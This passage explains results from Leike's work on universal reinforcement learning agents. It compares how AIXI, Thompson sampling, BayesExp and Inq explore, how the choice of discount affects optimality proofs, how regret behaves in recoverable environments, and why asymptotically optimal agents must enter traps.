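| Extra bits to run the old machine's programs | 4 | 20 |
| Expected information from one pull of the right lever | 0.44 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| Cycle from which this is enough to make BayesExp explore | 6 | About 2.2 billion |
| Average number of draws before Thompson sampling tries the right lever | 11 | About a million |
| AIXI | Never tries it | Never tries it |

For any number of draws, a small enough ε makes it almost certain that Thompson sampling obeys the dogma throughout. So there is no fixed time by which it will have tried the other lever on every universal machine. Asymptotic optimality doesn't require one, because an agent can waste any finite number of cycles and still satisfy it. Leike notes that this is in tension with discounting, which gives most weight to the near future. He would prefer guarantees for finite times, but considers them impossible in general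 environments without further assumptions.

### Opposite demands on the horizon

In ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent needs no added exploration if its horizon grows without limit. The proof compares the agent with a restart policy, which ignores everything the agent has seen so far, learns the environment from scratch, and then acts on what it has learned. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under the current weights, so its average shortfall can't exceed that of the restart policy. Its shortfall in the true environment is only one term of that average, which gives

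w(μ | h_t) · (shortfall in μ) ≤ average shortfall of the restart policy.

The weight of μ doesn't tend to zero, so it is enough for the right-hand side to tend to zero. Suppose learning from scratch takes 1,000 cycles. Under the quadratic discount, those cycles account for half of the remaining weight at age 1,000 but only 0.1 per cent at age 1,000,000, so an agent that restarts late enough loses almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, they account for more than 99.99 per cent at every age, so the argument fails.

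In the class of all computable environments, by contrast, a longer horizon makes learning harder, because a reward can be hidden as far ahead as the agent plans. The quadratic discount therefore suits a Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic environments, but no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal under it in the full class. With a geometric discount, Inq can be strongly optimal in the full class, but a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck in an ergodic environment.

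The conflict is less serious for an agent with an exploration rule, because Thompson sampling and even much simpler rules work in ergodic environments without a growing horizon. A designer can also choose an intermediate discount, such as Leike's suggested weights of e^(−√t)/√t, which give an effective horizon of about 44 cycles at age 1,000 and about 1,390 at age 1,000,000. This horizon grows without limit, as the ergodic result requires, but more slowly than the agent's age, as BayesExp requires. The discount doesn't meet Inq's condition, and no discount satisfies every theorem.

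This kind of discount also connects learning to undiscounted reward. An agent's regret over m cycles is the total expected reward of the best policy for those cycles minus the agent's own. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed any policy can switch to the optimal one and lose less and less value by having started late. He proves that in such an environment, the regret per cycle of an agent that is optimal in mean tends to zero, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. A geometric discount meets these conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy, because the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster as it aged.

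### What exploration costs in an environment with traps

Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality may not be worth having. Once an agent is in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, all policies are equally good, so the gap d_t is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem, as do Cohen and colleagues, who point out that an agent that destroyed itself in its first cycle would count as asymptotically optimal.

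An agent that meets the definition must also walk into some traps. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle in a room with a closed door. In one environment the door leads to a reward of 1 forever, and in another it leads to 0 forever. An agent that never opens the door falls short by 0.5 in every cycle of the first environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it there with probability one. Because the agent can't tell the two environments apart until it opens the door, it must also open it in the second. Leike credits Toby Ord with the general formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

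Suppose the prior odds are 999 to 1 that the door is deadly. AIXI values opening it at 0.001 and stays in the room. Thompson sampling opens it after about 1,000 draws on average. Opening the door is expected to yield 0.011 bits of information, so with η = 1, the setting in the grid experiments, Inq opens it within about 90 cycles on average. Inq's exploration rule counts only information, so it would open the door just as soon if the room gave a reward of 0.99.

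The exploring agents become independent of the reference machine in the limit by testing every possibility that has any weight, including the deadly ones. An agent that leaves some possibilities untested has to judge which are too dangerous to try. If its history contains no evidence about them, that judgement comes from its prior, and so from the reference machine, unless someone who knows the environment supplies it.
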